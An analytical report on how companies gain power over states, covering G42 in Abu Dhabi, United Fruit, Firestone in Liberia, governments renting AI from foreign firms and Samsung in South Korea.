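Suharto's relatives got rich from the state but mostly did not run it. In Abu Dhabi the same people run the state and profit from it, so it makes little sense to ask whether G42 has captured the government. G42 is at the absorption end of the scale from absorption to informal rule. Unlike Marcos's sugar and coconut barons, it has to compete for partners abroad, which probably makes it better managed. But there is no sign that it has a policy of its own that the ruler would dislike.

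Tahnoon's own position depends on his brother, the president, who made him chairman of the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, a fund of more than $750 billion, in 2023, according to AGSIW, a research institute on the Gulf. The president can also move assets out of Tahnoon's control. In early 2026, Abu Dhabi folded ADQ, a $263 billion state investor that Tahnoon had chaired, into a new fund under the crown prince, the president's son Khaled. Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi Builds a New Deal Machine Around Its Crown Prince* (2026) describes how much this added to Khaled's influence. Outsiders cannot tell whether Tahnoon minded, but the president could presumably replace him as chairman of G42 too.

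### When the ruler falls ill

A firm in such a regime could become more than the ruler's instrument if its engineers were irreplaceable and cared whom he appointed as chairman. G42 has some protection of this kind. Its foreign partners might leave if the ruler treated it badly, and MGX's newest fund, of nearly $50 billion, comes largely from outside investors, including pension funds. But the partners also constrain G42, which needs advanced American chips that the US government must approve for export. If G42 defied its own ruler, it would have to hope that the US government took its side.

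A better opportunity might come when nobody is firmly in charge. Marcos spent much of the early 1980s ill in bed, and his cronies began fighting among themselves. Families that had kept quiet for a decade became restless. Suppose Halden, the software company from the earlier examples, pays the soldiers and runs the police databases in a country whose ruler has just had a stroke. Everyone who hopes to succeed him needs the soldiers to be paid, but none can yet dismiss Halden's managers. For a few weeks, the company could set its own terms or quietly decide whose orders its systems accept. Once one contender controls the police, he can start replacing people again.

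Abu Dhabi had no such gap during the long illness of its previous ruler, Sheikh Khalifa. He kept the title of president until he died in 2022, but his health had failed years before. According to Chatham House, Western officials were calling his brother Mohamed the de facto ruler from the early 2010s. Mohamed was already in place, with his own hold on the security services, so it did not fall to a company to decide who would govern.

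The next succession could be less smooth. Axios' *UAE succession uncertainty put to rest as MBZ names son crown prince* (2023) notes that the constitution does not clearly define how succession should work, and observers had seen Tahnoon as a possible crown prince before Khaled got the post. Whale Hunting's *Rise of the would-be philosopher king*, an opinionated newsletter by investigative journalists, claims that Tahnoon argued for the throne to pass among the brothers first. The family has presented a united front since, and Tahnoon's formal duties include mentoring his nephew. If they fell out, control of G42 might help Tahnoon, but so would his intelligence contacts and his birth, and he would be using the firm to rule rather than ruling on its behalf.

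Researchers could use Fisman's method to notice if that changed. G42's subsidiary Presight is listed on the Abu Dhabi stock exchange. If its shares fell sharply on bad news about the president's health, investors would be treating it much like a company that depended on Suharto, whereas if they barely moved, investors would be expecting the next ruler to need it too. However, the test only works if rumours about the president's health reach the market, and the Emirati press is unlikely to print them.

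## United Fruit and Firestone: foreign companies in weak states

Suharto could end a company's privileges with a signature, but weak states such as Honduras and Liberia in the early 20th century often could not, because they depended on a foreign company for revenue, railways or credit. The most important of these companies were United Fruit, which grew bananas in nearly a dozen Latin American countries, and Firestone, which made tyres in Ohio and wanted its own supply of rubber. Both were American, so their power also depended on how far the US government would back them.

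### Land in return for railways

In 1884 Costa Rica wanted a railway from its capital to the Caribbean coast but had little money to build it. The government gave an American contractor, Minor Keith, a large concession of undeveloped land in return for completing the line. A concession is a long contract that gives a company land, resources or public functions on special terms. *Multinationals, Monopsony and Local Development* (Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten, 2020) reports that Keith planted bananas beside the track to feed his workers and then tried exporting them. The business grew into United Fruit, founded in 1899 with headquarters in Boston. QCostaRica reports that Keith also offered other Central American governments railways in return for land and tax exemptions. By 1930 the company held more than 1.3 million hectares in Latin America, an area larger than Jamaica.

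The bargain made sense for a poor government because the coastal land was almost empty and brought in no revenue. But the companies built railways where they wanted to grow bananas. In 1902 Honduras gave William Streich of Philadelphia a large concession in return for five miles of track, which would have spared local growers from sending their fruit to port by river barge. Visualizing the Americas' *Banana Republics* describes how companies took land and tax breaks under such deals without building lines of much use to the country. The banana companies' railways in Honduras stayed on the Caribbean coast and never reached the capital.

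In Guatemala, control of the railway gave United Fruit influence over government policy. Its affiliate, International Railways of Central America, ran the line from the capital to the Atlantic. United Fruit also controlled the docks at the end of the line and had its own fleet of ships. Coffee exporters who disliked the freight rates had no other practical route to the Atlantic. A minister who wanted to tax bananas had to consider that if the trains stopped, the government would also lose the customs duties on everyone else's trade. Minority shareholders in the railway later persuaded a New York court that United Fruit had paid too little to move its own bananas.

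### A banana planter chooses a president

In Honduras, several companies competed for favours. Manuel Bonilla, who became president in 1903, gave them tax exemptions and permission to build wharves and roads, according to Country Studies. His successor, Miguel Dávila, helped them too, but in 1910 Dávila's government gave the Vaccaro brothers of New Orleans a railway concession that banned any rival line within 20 kilometres. This angered Samuel Zemurray, who had just formed the Cuyamel Fruit Company.

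Zemurray had another reason to want Dávila gone. Honduras owed foreign bondholders far more than it could pay, and Washington was negotiating a treaty under which American bankers would refinance the debt. The bankers would want control of the customs houses as security, and their collector was unlikely to let Zemurray import equipment duty-free.

In late 1910 Zemurray hired an American mercenary, Lee Christmas, to overthrow Dávila, and chose Bonilla to replace him as president. *The ousting of the president of Honduras, 1911* describes how Christmas had to evade the Secret Service in New Orleans before he could sail. According to Time's *United Fruit Obeys*, Zemurray cooked dinner for Bonilla on his yacht that December and gave him his own coat, joking that he had already bet all his money on Bonilla.

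The rebels sailed in a former American navy ship, the *Hornet*, and soon took several coastal towns. Washington mediated between the two sides without openly backing Zemurray, and Dávila resigned. Bonilla won the election that followed, while American prosecutors pursued US citizens for taking part in an illegal expedition, as recorded in the Office of the Historian's *Revolution; friendly mediation of the United States*. The Honduran congress had meanwhile rejected the loan treaty, and the US Senate never approved it.

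The campaign group World Rainforest Movement reports that Zemurray got the banana tax abolished and received more land, while Christmas became head of the armed forces. Few companies have come so close to picking a head of state. But Bonilla was a former president with his own followers, and Zemurray's demands mostly concerned the banana business. This was state capture, and Zemurray may have informally ruled the north coast, but there is less evidence that he ran the rest of the country.

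Competition between the companies gave Honduran politicians a choice of patron but did not make politics more independent. In the 1920s Cuyamel tended to support the Liberal party and United Fruit the National party, and both parties used armed force as well as election campaigns. Having several suppliers protects a government if they compete on price and service, but much less if each one finances a faction. United Fruit bought Cuyamel in 1929, and in 1933 Zemurray, by then a major shareholder, took control of United Fruit.

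### Guatemala's land reform and the coup of 1954

By the early 1950s United Fruit owned more than 550,000 acres in Guatemala, largely because of deals with past dictatorships, according to Christian Ethics Today's *Before Venezuela’s Oil, There Were Guatemala’s Bananas*. Guatemalans had ended military rule in 1944, and in 1950 they elected Jacobo Árbenz, who wanted to give land to peasants. A law of June 1952 let the state take uncultivated land from large estates and pay the owners, in government bonds, the value they had declared for tax.

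United Fruit left most of its land idle, saying it needed reserves because Panama disease, a fungus, kept ruining its plantations. When the Árbenz government took a large tract in 1953, it offered about $600,000, based on the company's own declared values. The government had accepted those values for years, though the Foreign Service Journal (2004) notes that the company had understated them to avoid taxes. The State Department demanded nearly $16 million on the company's behalf.

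The CIA armed a small force of exiles under Carlos Castillo Armas, who invaded in June 1954. The army would not fight for Árbenz, and he resigned on 27 June. Castillo Armas became president and returned the company's land.

Historians disagree about why Washington acted. In *Bitter Fruit* (1982), Stephen Schlesinger and Stephen Kinzer argue that its main aim was to protect United Fruit. The Foreign Service Journal reports that John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, and his brother Allen, who ran the CIA, both owned stock in the company, but that there is no proof the company helped organise or carry out the coup. According to Kirkland's summary of the debate, Piero Gleijeses rejects the search for a single villain, and Jim Handy puts more weight on conflicts inside Guatemala. *The United Fruit Lobby* (Marshall, 2024) discusses new evidence of the company's political influence but still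 concludes that fear of communism was Washington's main motive.

Five days after Árbenz resigned, the US Justice Department sued United Fruit for monopolising the banana trade. A settlement in 1958 required the company to set up a competitor and sell its shares in the Guatemalan railway. The lawsuit is evidence that the US government did not put United Fruit's interests first, although the officials who brought it had not planned the coup.

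Bolivia's new government nationalised the largest tin mines in 1952, and Washington responded with aid. The mines' main owners were Bolivian, and American officials did not regard the government as communist, so the comparison fits either explanation.

United Fruit also paid its publicist, Edward Bernays, to run a long campaign to make Americans more afraid of communism in Guatemala. Globeistan's *Watch out for the top banana* describes the campaign, drawing on 53 boxes of his papers. So even if fear of communism was the main motive for the coup, the company could have contributed to that fear. It is difficult to say how much, because American officials had many other reasons to fear communism in 1954. Marshall's conclusion seems the most plausible, that United Fruit could lobby for intervention but probably would not have got a coup if Washington had seen Árbenz as an ordinary reformer.

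### Why the company treated workers better in Costa Rica

United Fruit had about 8.5 per cent of Costa Rica's land and accounted for 58 per cent of its exports in 1950. It built houses, shops, schools and hospitals on its plantations, and ran a funeral car on its railway. Simply comparing living standards on its land with those in the rest of the country would not isolate the company's effect, because it had chosen flat land suited to bananas.

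Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten found a stretch of the concession's boundary whose placement was close to random. In 1904 a decree settled a dispute over the concession's limits by making some of the disputed land state property. Its southern edge was supposed to follow the Reventazón River, but officials did not want to break up existing plots, so the boundary only roughly followed the river. The decree also banned the sale of the state's side back to the company, which kept the line in place until United Fruit left in 1984. The area had been almost uninhabited before the company came, and the land within five kilometres of the line has the same elevation, slope and temperature on both sides. A sudden change in living standards at the line is therefore probably due to the company.

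The researchers used four censuses from 1973 to 2011, covering nearly 8,800 households near the boundary. They counted a household as poor if it fell short in housing, sanitation, schooling or the ability to support its members. On average across the four censuses, about 48 per cent of the households were poor, and those on the company's side were 12 percentage points less likely to be poor. In 1973 they were 29 per cent less likely to be poor, but a little over half of that gap had closed by 2011.

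When Méndez and Van Patten drew false boundaries two kilometres to either side of the real one, the difference disappeared. Migrants to the company's land had less schooling than migrants elsewhere, so the company had not simply attracted better-educated families. In a supplement to the published version, the researchers report a gap of 10 percentage points along all parts of the boundary where the geography matched.

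The most likely explanation is the company's spending on its workers and their families. Between 1947 and 1963 it spent 23 per cent more per pupil than the government did. The company spent this money because workers kept leaving. In the early 1920s, one superintendent estimated that labourers in his division stayed for less than two months on average, and many could earn good money on coffee farms at harvest time.

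Suppose a coffee farm offers a labourer $10 a week. To hire him, United Fruit has to offer something he values at least as much, perhaps $7 in wages plus a house, a school and a clinic that together are worth $3 to him. The clinic also keeps him fit for work, so the company may prefer building it to paying him more. If soldiers stop him from leaving, the company can pay him $7 or less and provide no clinic.

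Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten tested this and found that parts of the company's land closer to good coffee country did better in later decades. For each percentage point increase in the coffee suitability of nearby land, households were 2.8 points less likely to be poor in 2000 and 2011. The researchers call this calculation "heroic" because it assumes that nearby coffee land affected later poverty only through the wages workers could have earned. In their economic model, United Fruit raised Costa Rica's overall welfare by 2.9 per cent, but would have lowered it by 6 per cent if workers had been half as mobile.

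United Fruit's treatment of its workers depended partly on what each government allowed. The company did not trap them in Costa Rica, where democratic institutions were relatively strong and parties competed for banana workers' support. Coffee growers there, who had political influence, also needed workers who could move at harvest time. In Colombia, the armed forces stopped banana workers from forming unions and leaving the plantations.

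The study does not show that United Fruit's political influence was harmless, because families on both sides of the line lived under the same national government. If the company kept taxes low or blocked a law, both sides would have suffered, and the comparison could not detect the harm.

### Firestone's loan to Liberia

Liberia's rulers were descendants of black American settlers who controlled the capital, Monrovia, far better than the interior. British and French colonies surrounded the country, and it owed money to European creditors. Liberians also had bad memories of foreign loans. Gardner (2026) describes a London party at which Liberia's negotiators and British investors celebrated a loan arranged under President Edward Roye. Public anger over the loan helped force Roye from office in 1871.

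In 1921 the US government agreed to lend Liberia money under a plan that let the American president name a commission to supervise Liberia's finances. Liberia ratified the agreement, but Congress did not, as Harrison later explained to the Treasury in *The Assistant Secretary of State (Harrison) to the Under Secretary*. Liberia therefore still needed a lender when Harvey Firestone began looking for land to grow rubber outside British control.

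The Liberian government saw the danger of having one company as both tenant and creditor. In a 1925 letter published by the Office of the Historian, it told the American legation that it would sign on the understanding that neither Firestone nor his rubber company would supply the money. But Firestone insisted on a loan. According to Liberia Past and Present's *The Firestone loan*, he wanted to pay off the European creditors so their governments couldn't use the debt as a pretext to interfere. He set up a separate lender, the Finance Corporation of America, which may have satisfied the wording of Liberia's condition but defeated its purpose.

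Under the 1926 agreements, Firestone could lease up to a million acres for 99 years at six cents an acre a year. According to *President Charles King*, from Liberia Past and Present, this was 4 per cent of the country and nearly 10 per cent of its arable land, and Firestone was exempt from almost all present and future taxes. The linked loan was for up to $5 million at 7 per cent interest. If Firestone had leased every acre and Liberia had borrowed the full amount, the rent would have been $60,000 a year and the interest $350,000.

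An American financial adviser chosen by the US government had to approve Liberia's budget each year. Liberia also could not take out another loan without the Finance Corporation's written consent. This was probably the harshest condition, because it let the corporation stop Liberia from switching to another lender, which dissatisfied borrowers can normally do.

The State Department had pressed Liberia to reach a deal, and Firestone also wanted its help afterwards. The younger Firestone, vice-president of the plantations company, asked the department to approve a clause that gave the department a role in arbitrating disputes, and to act when called on. A disagreement over rubber could then become a matter between Liberia and the United States.

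### Liberia stops paying

In 1930 a League of Nations commission found that Liberian officials had used soldiers to round up labourers and ship them to the Spanish island of Fernando Po for private profit. The commission did not find that Firestone knowingly used forced labour, although government recruiters had earlier supplied the company with workers who had little choice. President Charles King resigned. For the next four years, the League and the State Department tried to get Liberia to accept a reform plan. Feick (2017) notes that historians cite American business interests as a crucial reason for Washington's involvement.

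King's successor was Edwin Barclay, who as secretary of state had tried to keep Firestone from becoming Liberia's creditor. Washington refused to recognise his government. The Depression had cut Liberia's revenue, and loan payments and the foreign advisers' salaries took much of what remained. In December 1932 Liberia suspended payments on the loan.

By several accounts, Firestone asked Washington to send a warship to Monrovia. The request had precedent, since the United States had often sent warships to Honduras as American investments there grew, according to Gale's *Revolution in Honduras and American Business*. The State Department protested against the suspension, but the new president, Franklin Roosevelt, would not use force and sent a negotiator instead. He wrote in 1933 that Firestone had gone into Liberia at his own financial risk and that rescuing his investment was not the department's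 business.

Barclay also refused to accept the League's plan in full because it would have given foreign advisers too much power. The League withdrew it in 1934. In March 1935 Liberia and the Finance Corporation signed a new agreement that cut the interest rate to 5 per cent and let the government pay for basic services before it paid its creditor. The United States recognised Barclay's government the same year.

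Firestone had little choice but to compromise. Rubber trees take about seven years to yield, so after years of planting it was only beginning to harvest. It could not move the trees, and the loan would be worth even less if the Liberian government collapsed. But Barclay had won only better terms on the debt and had gained no control over the company, which still produced 57 per cent of Liberia's agricultural output in 1972.

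### One employer, one lender, one carrier

These companies were powerful because a government that quarrelled with one of them over taxes, for example, also risked losing rail service, jobs and loans. Suppose a government collects $100,000 a month, of which $25,000 comes from a banana company's taxes and duties and $40,000 from duties on other goods that travel on the company's railway. If the government raises the banana tax to collect another $5,000 and the company stops the trains, $65,000 is at risk. Thousands of the company's workers may also lose their wages. If the company is the government's only permitted lender, it can refuse a loan to cover the shortfall.

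A stoppage would also hurt the company, because its bananas would rot and it could not move its plantations. A stubborn government might therefore win unless the company's home government intervened. Árbenz and Barclay both defied American companies, but the United States overthrew Árbenz and negotiated with Barclay. This probably depended more on how American officials saw each country than on how much each company stood to lose.

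Dictators were also unreliable allies. Bucheli's *Multinational corporations, totalitarian regimes and economic nationalism* (2008) found that Central American dictators sided with United Fruit only while it brought them economic stability. When it no longer could, they allied with workers against it and demanded more of its income. Bucheli and Kim's *Political Institutional Change, Obsolescing Legitimacy, and Multinational Corporations* (2012) uses selectorate theory to explain why close ties to a ruler can become a liability. A new ruler has a different winning coalition to reward, and a foreign company that enriched the previous one is an obvious source of money.

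In 1974 several banana-exporting countries agreed to tax exports. Acting together made it harder for a company to punish one of them by buying from another. United Fruit's successor, United Brands, agreed to pay a Honduran official $2.5 million and paid half of it, and Honduras halved its new tax. This was state capture because the bribe bought a change in the rule itself. This time the company's home government damaged the company's position abroad. American regulators exposed the payment in 1975, and the Honduran army removed the president.

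Guatemala eventually bypassed the railway by building a highway beside it, which Árbenz had planned and later governments finished. Lorries took much of the railway's traffic, and in 1968 the state took over the line. The second route did more to free exporters from the company than any promise of fair treatment could have. A country that relies on one foreign AI provider might likewise gain more from a second provider than from the first one's promises.

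## Countries that rent their AI from a foreign firm

Few governments could build a frontier AI model, so most get theirs from foreign companies. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, developing countries can benefit from AI without building such models, though they need to adapt imported tools to local languages and institutions. Countries that import AI depend on the supplier and on what the supplier's government allows it to sell.

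Since 2025, American developers have made agreements with countries. Through its OpenAI for Countries programme, OpenAI offers to help build data centres abroad "in coordination with the US government". Microsoft sells AI to ministries that already use its office software and cloud services. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish models that any government can download, and Huawei sells equipment to run them on.

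### What governments sign

Many of the new agreements commit neither side to much. Britain and OpenAI agreed in July 2025 to look for uses of AI in government, explore new data centres and share information about security risks. The UK Government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) describes the deal as voluntary and not legally binding, and leaves future purchases open. That October the Ministry of Justice arranged for civil servants to use ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *The next chapter for UK sovereign AI* (2025) announced that business customers could keep their data in Britain. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI paused Stargate UK, its British data-centre project, in April 2026.

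Under a deal with OpenAI, Malta offers a free year of ChatGPT Plus to anyone registered with its online identity system who completes a free course on AI. OpenAI (2026) calls this the first partnership of its kind. Neither side disclosed the price, but a year's subscription for all 540,000 inhabitants would cost about $130 million at the normal rate. OpenAI gets a population used to its product, and probably some renewals when the free year ends.

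Rwanda signed a three-year memorandum with Anthropic in February 2026. Anthropic promised to support the health ministry's work on cervical cancer and malaria, and to give government developers training, access to its Claude models and usage credits. The memorandum also covers 2,000 Claude licences for teachers, which were part of an earlier agreement. Anthropic did not say in its announcement who will hold the data or what the ministries will pay when the credits run out.

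El Salvador went much further in a 2023 law, *Decreto N.° 840* of El Salvador's Legislative Assembly, which names Google as the state's "strategic partner". The law guarantees that public bodies can budget at least $500 million for Google's services. Nearshore Americas, a trade publication, reports that the deal runs for seven years, which averages about $71 million a year. A public body that needs software must normally ask Google first, and can hold an ordinary tender if Google's offer doesn't meet its needs. The law exempts these purchases from procurement rules and requires the ministry in charge to hear Google's opinion before issuing guidelines. It leaves data custody and termination to the contracts. In *Google plans to establish operations in El Salvador* (2023), Google Cloud promised an office and a version of its cloud service for the country.

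El Salvador's law favours Google by name over its competitors, but the text does not show who asked for the privileges, so it is unclear whether this is state capture. The preamble suggests capture, since it records that the agreement with Google came first and provided for the government to send parliament any bills the project needed. But President Nayib Bukele proposed the law, and his party had the votes to pass or repeal it. Google's position may resemble that of Suharto's favoured companies, except that losing El Salvador would barely affect Google.

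Storing data at home gives a government less control than it may expect. Under the 2018 CLOUD Act, American authorities can use a warrant to demand data that an American company controls, even if the company stores it abroad.

### The health system Kenya does not own

Kenya's contract for a national health-insurance system shows what a government may accept when it rents something it cannot do without, although the contract is not for AI. The State Department for Medical Services' *Annual Report and Financial Statements for the year ended 30th June 2024* includes a critical audit by Kenya's auditor-general, Nancy Gathungu. The department chose a consortium without competitive bidding and agreed a price of about 105 billion shillings. The consortium hosts the system and keeps the software and all intellectual property, while the state gets the physical infrastructure. Disputes go to arbitration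 under London rules.

The consortium takes 2.5 per cent of members' contributions, 5 per cent of hospitals' claims and 1.5 per cent of charges for tracking medical products, rather than a fixed fee. It expects to collect 111 billion shillings over ten years. According to Nation, a Kenyan newspaper, a company registered in the United Arab Emirates owns 59.55 per cent of the consortium, and the Kenyan telephone company Safaricom owns 22.56 per cent.

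The clause Gathungu quotes forbids officials to use their access to the system to build a competitor. This is narrower than her claim that the contract forbids the state to develop a competing system. The difference may be small in practice, since a replacement would need the records and would have to do the same job.

The government disputes her account. The health minister told Nation that a state agency has custody of the systems. According to Nairobi Leo, David Ndii, an economic adviser to President William Ruto, wrote that the state had spent nothing on the platform and that users would pay about 50 shillings per hospital visit. Even if both are right, the state would find it hard to stop using the platform. In a speech examined in Africa Check's *Kenya* (2026), Ruto said the insurance authority had registered 33.7 million people by November 2026.

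### The cost of changing supplier

Suppose Halden, the software company from the earlier examples, runs a benefits office that pays 600,000 families. It charges $20 million a year, and a rival offers to do the same work for $12 million. To switch, the ministry has to move and check the records, rebuild the links to banks and the tax office, and hire extra caseworkers to deal with mistakes. It also has to keep Halden for a year while it tests the new system.

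| Cost over five years, in $ million | Stay with Halden | Switch to the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Halden's fees | 100 | 20 |
| Rival's fees | 0 | 60 |
| Moving and checking records | 0 | 15 |
| Rebuilding links to other systems | 0 | 15 |
| Extra caseworkers | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 120 |

The ministry stays with Halden, although the rival is 40 per cent cheaper. Leaving would save money only if Halden raised its fee above $25 million, which is more than twice the rival's price.

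If the ministry had kept its own copy of the records and owned the links, those two jobs would cost $5 million instead of $30 million. Switching would then cost $95 million in total, and Halden would have to cut its fee to about $19 million to keep the contract. So the ministry's bargaining power depends heavily on who owns the software and data around the model. If Rwanda's developers use Claude to write programs that the state owns, they could probably connect those programs to another company's model later, whereas Kenya would have to replace a whole system. AI may also make switching cheaper, because coding models can do much of the rebuilding.

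A sudden stop in service would be more dangerous than a high price. If the office once had 3,000 caseworkers, each responsible for 200 families, and now has 300, the remaining staff could handle only 60,000 families by hand. If the ministry had kept the payment list, it could repeat last month's payments to everyone else for a few months, until too many people had moved, died or lost their jobs.

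Ordinary contracts offer limited protection against this. OpenAI's terms for American public bodies that buy through one reseller allow the company to change its service. If a change materially reduces what the service can do, the customer has five business days to give 30 days' notice that it is leaving, which is of little use to an office that needs a year to switch.

### Would AI-assisted coups come to these countries first?

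Some people who worry about AI-enabled seizures of power expect the first ones to happen in countries that use frontier AI but do not produce it. Such countries may become too dependent on a foreign model to stop using it, and their courts and parliaments are often weak. The firm's safeguards may also not protect people outside its home country. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes Anthropic's refusal in 2026 to lift two limits on military use of Claude, one of which covered mass surveillance of Americans but did not mention anyone else. A firm or its government might therefore help a small group take power abroad in return for minerals, market access or political support.

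The argument that countries renting AI from a foreign firm are vulnerable to capture rests mostly on analogy, often with United Fruit. The closest thing to direct evidence involves Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker. In August 2019 The Wall Street Journal, citing senior security officials, reported that Huawei technicians had personally helped two African governments spy on their opponents. According to the report, they helped Ugandan authorities get into the WhatsApp and Skype accounts of Bobi Wine, a pop star and opposition politician. They also helped Zambia's government get into the communications of bloggers who ran a pro-opposition news site, and police then tracked and arrested the bloggers. DW's *Huawei, Africa and the global reach of surveillance tech* (2019) notes that Huawei and both governments vigorously denied the report. Celfocus' *Under surveillance* adds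 that the newspaper did not confirm any direct link to Huawei's executives or the Chinese government, so the technicians may have acted on their own.

If the report is accurate, the technicians served rulers who were already in office. Incumbent governments also used Huawei's facial-recognition cameras in Uganda and Serbia, where War on the Rocks (2020) described governments that were becoming more repressive. A supplier has a commercial reason to help the ruler, because the ruler signs the contracts. This help did not guarantee that a ruler stayed in office. Uganda's President Yoweri Museveni won the 2021 election, but Zambia's President Edgar Lungu lost his that August and left office.

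There is some evidence that imported technology helps rulers entrench themselves, but almost none that a foreign firm would use it to replace them. No publicly known coup has depended on AI. The first such coup may well happen in a poor country, but coups have long been more common in poor countries, so that alone would not show that renting AI caused it.

AI might not make it much easier to seize power in the poorest states. A few hundred soldiers can be enough to take the capital, and a government that still uses paper records has few computer systems to take over. Forethought's worry that AI could replace a would-be dictator's soldiers and officials applies best to countries with weak courts that have automated much of their policing and administration. Many of those countries are not especially poor.

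### Nigeria's ban on Twitter

Nigeria showed in 2021 that a government without a large technology industry can win a dispute with an American company. In June, Twitter deleted a post by President Muhammadu Buhari that threatened separatists in the south-east. Two days later the government suspended Twitter's operations in the country, and telephone companies blocked the site. The government lifted the ban seven months later, in January 2022, saying that Twitter had agreed to register a company in Nigeria, appoint a local representative, pay taxes and give officials a direct channel for complaints about posts.

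Nigeria could sustain a long dispute with Twitter because the company wanted access to Africa's most populous country and no ministry relied on its platform to pay pensions. Even so, many Nigerians could not reach their audiences or customers without bypassing the block. A government whose benefits office ran on Halden's software would be in a much weaker position. So would a small country, because losing the revenue from Malta or Rwanda would hardly affect an AI firm.

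Rival suppliers help small countries more, because a government can switch from one American firm to another or to a Chinese one. It can also run an open model on its own computers, and no company can shut off a downloaded copy. However, the government still needs chips and engineers, and if it rents computers from a foreign cloud company, it depends on that company instead.

Being able to switch suppliers or run its own model protects the state from its supplier but may leave citizens worse off. If one firm refuses to help track the opposition, the ruler can buy from a less scrupulous competitor. If he runs the model himself, there may be nobody in a position to refuse him.

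### The ruler, the firm and the firm's government

In ordinary times, the local ruler has the most power over a country that rents its AI from a foreign firm. He chooses the supplier, decides which ministries use the AI and for what, and commands the police. The Huawei and Nigerian episodes fit this pattern, as does Google's position in El Salvador. Democracy limits what he can do with the technology, but not because the supplier insists on it.

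The firm's home government can make the strongest threat from outside, because it can stop the firm from selling and restrict the chips that a rival supplier would need. OpenAI presents its overseas programme partly as a way to promote American technology, and its security plan for the programme lists maintaining technology leadership among the aims. But every use of this threat encourages customers to look for other suppliers. According to The Cairo Review, Washington's temporary restriction on access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model in 2026 made open models, particularly Chinese ones, more attractive.

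The foreign firm usually has less power than the country's ruler or the firm's home government. High switching costs let it overcharge and resist unwelcome rules, but it cannot easily defy both governments. It could gain power over the state itself if the ministries could not work without it, no rival could replace it in time, and its home government either backed it or paid no attention. Small, poor countries with one supplier are closest to meeting these conditions. A firm in that position would be more likely to protect its contract than to choose a president, but a president who needed its software to pay the police would have to listen to it on other matters too.

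## South Korea and Samsung: a dominant company in a democracy

Samsung developed under the South Korean government, which it later bribed, whereas the foreign suppliers that rent AI to other countries are backed by their home governments. Samsung is a group of companies run by one family, and its largest, Samsung Electronics, makes memory chips and phones. No company matters more to South Korea, which has held free presidential elections since 1987. Control of the group has passed from the founder, Lee Byung-chull, to his son Lee Kun-hee and then to his grandson Lee Jae-yong.

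### A state that controlled credit

Lee Byung-chull was in Tokyo when General Park Chung-hee seized power in May 1961, and learned there that he topped the new regime's list of corrupt businessmen. In *Lee Byung-chull*, Lankov (2014) writes that Park agreed to forgive Lee's past offences if Lee helped him industrialise the country. According to Commoncog, a site of business case studies, Lee also gave up his bank holdings to avoid jail.

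Park nationalised the banks and steered their loans to firms he favoured. The family conglomerates, known as chaebol, could not own banks, according to a San José State University history of the system. Lim and Hahm (2016) call the arrangement a risk partnership in *Turning a Crisis into an Opportunity*. The government lent cheaply, guaranteed firms' foreign debts, and chose which firms to support based on how much they exported.

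Suppose a company has $100 million of its own money and $400 million in one-year loans from state banks. If the banks refuse to renew the loans, the company would have to sell most of its factories to repay them. The government can therefore ruin the company within a year without going to court.

In 1966, while building a fertiliser plant, Samsung took chemicals imported for making fertiliser and sold them to a saccharin maker that the Lee family controlled. The profit was only about $40,000, but an opposition politician was so angry that he threw a can of excrement in parliament. A court sentenced Lee's second son to five years in jail. Lee resigned as chairman and gave the state 51 per cent of the plant. Park's government could punish Samsung's owner and still use the firm, which it picked in the 1970s to lead the new shipbuilding industry.

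Park's successor, Chun Doo-hwan, was just as forceful. In 1980 he merged Samsung's television station into the state broadcaster, and in 1985 his government broke up Kukje, one of the largest chaebol, after its banks cut off credit. *Legal Change in Post-Authoritarian South Korea* uses the break-up to show how powerful the state was before 1988.

Business had some power too. In 1972 Park responded to indebted companies by freezing repayment of their informal loans for three years, at the lenders' expense. David Kang called this balance "mutual hostages".

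### More freedom, the same protection

Democracy weakened the state's bargaining position with business. Kang (2002), in *Bad Loans to Good Friends*, argues that business gained more influence over policy after 1987. This fits poorly with the view that a larger winning coalition protects a government from capture. Politicians had more people to satisfy, but they also had to pay for competitive campaigns and could no longer threaten firms as freely as military rulers could.

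The chaebol also found other sources of credit. They took over insurers, merchant banks and investment companies, sold bonds, and borrowed foreign money through Korean banks. Lim and Hahm describe the result as "de-control without de-protection". The government stopped telling the chaebol what to build, but lenders still expected a government rescue, so they had little reason to check whether a new factory would be profitable.

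In 1997 several large companies went bankrupt and foreign banks stopped renewing their loans. Foreign debts falling due within a year were more than twice the country's currency reserves, and bad loans reached 28 per cent of GDP. The government had to borrow from the International Monetary Fund.

The crisis also let the government be tougher on the chaebol. When Daewoo, then the second largest, collapsed in 1999, the government let it be broken up. Samsung lost its car business, but the Lee family kept control of the rest of the group. Samsung Electronics later earned so much abroad that the state could no longer discipline it by withholding loans. The state still had prosecutors, tax inspectors and the power to change company law.

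### How large Samsung is now

Samsung Electronics exported $200.9 billion of goods between July 2025 and June 2026, according to The Korea Herald's *Samsung Electronics wins record $200b export award amid AI memory boom* (2026). South Korea's total exports for 2026 passed $1 trillion on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea’s exports top US$1 trillion for first time on chip boom* (2026). The two periods only partly overlap and exports were rising fast, so Samsung's share of the country's exports from July 2025 to June 2026 was more than a fifth and probably a little under a quarter. These figures count the full price of goods leaving the country, including any imported parts, but not the phones Samsung makes in Vietnam.

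The boom has made the economy more dependent on a few companies. The ten largest exporters accounted for 60.9 per cent of exports in the third quarter of 2026, up 20.3 percentage points from a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's conglomerate exports double in Q3* (2026). The second-largest memory maker, SK hynix, exported about $71 billion in the year to June, so Samsung has a serious rival at home.

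A Samsung Electronics share cost 193,200 won on 1 December 2026, according to Lee Hyo-jin's (2026) *KOSPI extends 4-day winning streak as strong chip exports lift investor sentiment*. With almost 6 billion ordinary shares, the company was worth more than 1,100 trillion won, probably about a quarter of the main stock market. That value reflects what investors expect Samsung to earn, and foreigners own about half of the company. But millions of Koreans also own shares, as does the National Pension Service, which invests the country's public pension savings.

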